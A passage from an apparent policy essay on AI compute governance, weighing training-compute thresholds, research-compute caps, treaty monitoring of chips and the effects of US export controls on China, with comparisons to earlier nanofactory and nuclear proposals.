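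机器之心 reports that Anthropic has wanted a lower threshold, 10²⁵, since June 2026. At a sixfold yearly gain, this would make up for about 15 months of progress, after which regulators would have to lower it again. Each reduction would also cover more companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former Trump adviser, as saying that a draft federal bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he says that the leading models use roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times as many. Kaplan's figures suggest that this estimate is too high for most of Anthropic's models. But Sacks is right that a low threshold would burden small developers, unless the law also exempted them based on revenue or spending.

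The figures matter even more for a treaty. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called them bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish advances in training methods, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to use them. If much smaller groups could use them, publication would help secret projects.

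Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest ones may have used more. He guessed that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods would reduce this to about 10²⁶. If he is right, a hidden project would still need tens of thousands of H100s. According to another reply, secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long. This is probably the best reading of the evidence. A cap is still useful, but falling compute needs limit how long it works unless governments also restrict the research that lowers those needs, as the draft treaty would.

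Regulators might also base limits on a measure of the model itself instead of the number of operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan considers it a useful research tool but a poor limit. OpenAI's o3 had a slightly worse loss than GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but scored higher on Anthropic's capability index (149 against 137). A limit between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also wants developers to test finished models, with outside evaluators working inside the companies.

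That would move much of the control from the machine to the product, the part of CRN's scheme that relied most on human judgement.

### What compute still limits

Developers still want enormous amounts of compute. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company may train its final model in a fairly small run, but it uses far more compute to run experiments, produce training data and serve customers.

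The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that compute for the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. The leaders were using both better methods and more chips, so a small project that could reproduce last year's best model would still be behind. This lag is some comfort if the danger comes from having the most capable model in the world, but less if a model of a certain ability can help someone make a biological weapon, because that ability stays dangerous even after the leaders have built more capable models.

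These figures are a reason to limit a company's total research compute rather than single training runs. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes this case with a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. METR, an independent research group, had attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI doing part of the work. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is less than half if one counts the extra compute Anthropic would have bought to keep up with its more productive researchers.

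In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute. The formula implies that progress slows by about 42 per cent if the company's labour stays the same. But if its total compute grows fourfold a year, capability research will have as much compute as before the cut after about ten months. A lasting slowdown would need a cap on the amount of research compute as well as its share.

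### Whether restrictions speed up rivals

Phoenix and Treder warned that too much restriction would encourage people to develop nanofactories in secret. Export controls on chips partly test this warning, because China has had a strong reason to develop its own chips and the resources to try.

Some of the evidence supports CRN. In August 2023, less than a year after the first controls, Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China. DeepSeek learned to train its models with less computing power. It trained V3, the model underlying R1, on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the American rules. The run took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the European threshold.

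Nvidia's weakened export chips are the closest thing so far to an approved nanofactory, because they were limited products meant to satisfy most of the demand. Chinese companies bought them eagerly, but in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20, a later export model, could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied it, but officials went on to discourage companies from buying the chip. Any government offered a nanofactory that foreigners really could shut down remotely would probably have the same suspicion.

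There is also good evidence that the controls have held China back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese manufacturers still cannot buy ASML's best machines, and the substitutes are much less efficient. The smuggling is further evidence, since people would not pay extra and risk prison for American chips if domestic ones were as good.

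It is hard to say how much of China's effort the controls caused. Its government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls began, so it would have tried to become independent anyway. The controls made this more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market, but they also denied Chinese companies equipment that would have made the task easier. The available evidence shows that China has had less compute than it wanted, but not whether the controls will speed up or delay the development of its own advanced chip industry.

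CRN's warning applies more strongly to nanofactories than to chips. A country that builds one working nanofactory no longer needs a foreign supplier, but making millions of good chips takes many kinds of machines, materials and skills that a country may still lack after making one. Restricting chips can therefore delay a rival by years, even if it makes the rival try harder.

But a treaty would need China's agreement, which export controls may make harder to get. Hatz recounts the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one account because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did better two decades later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. Hatz also reviews "Chips for Peace", a proposal to combine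 domestic safety rules with a promise to share the benefits of AI, and to withhold chips only from countries that refused to join. CRN offered a fairly similar bargain with its restricted nanofactory.
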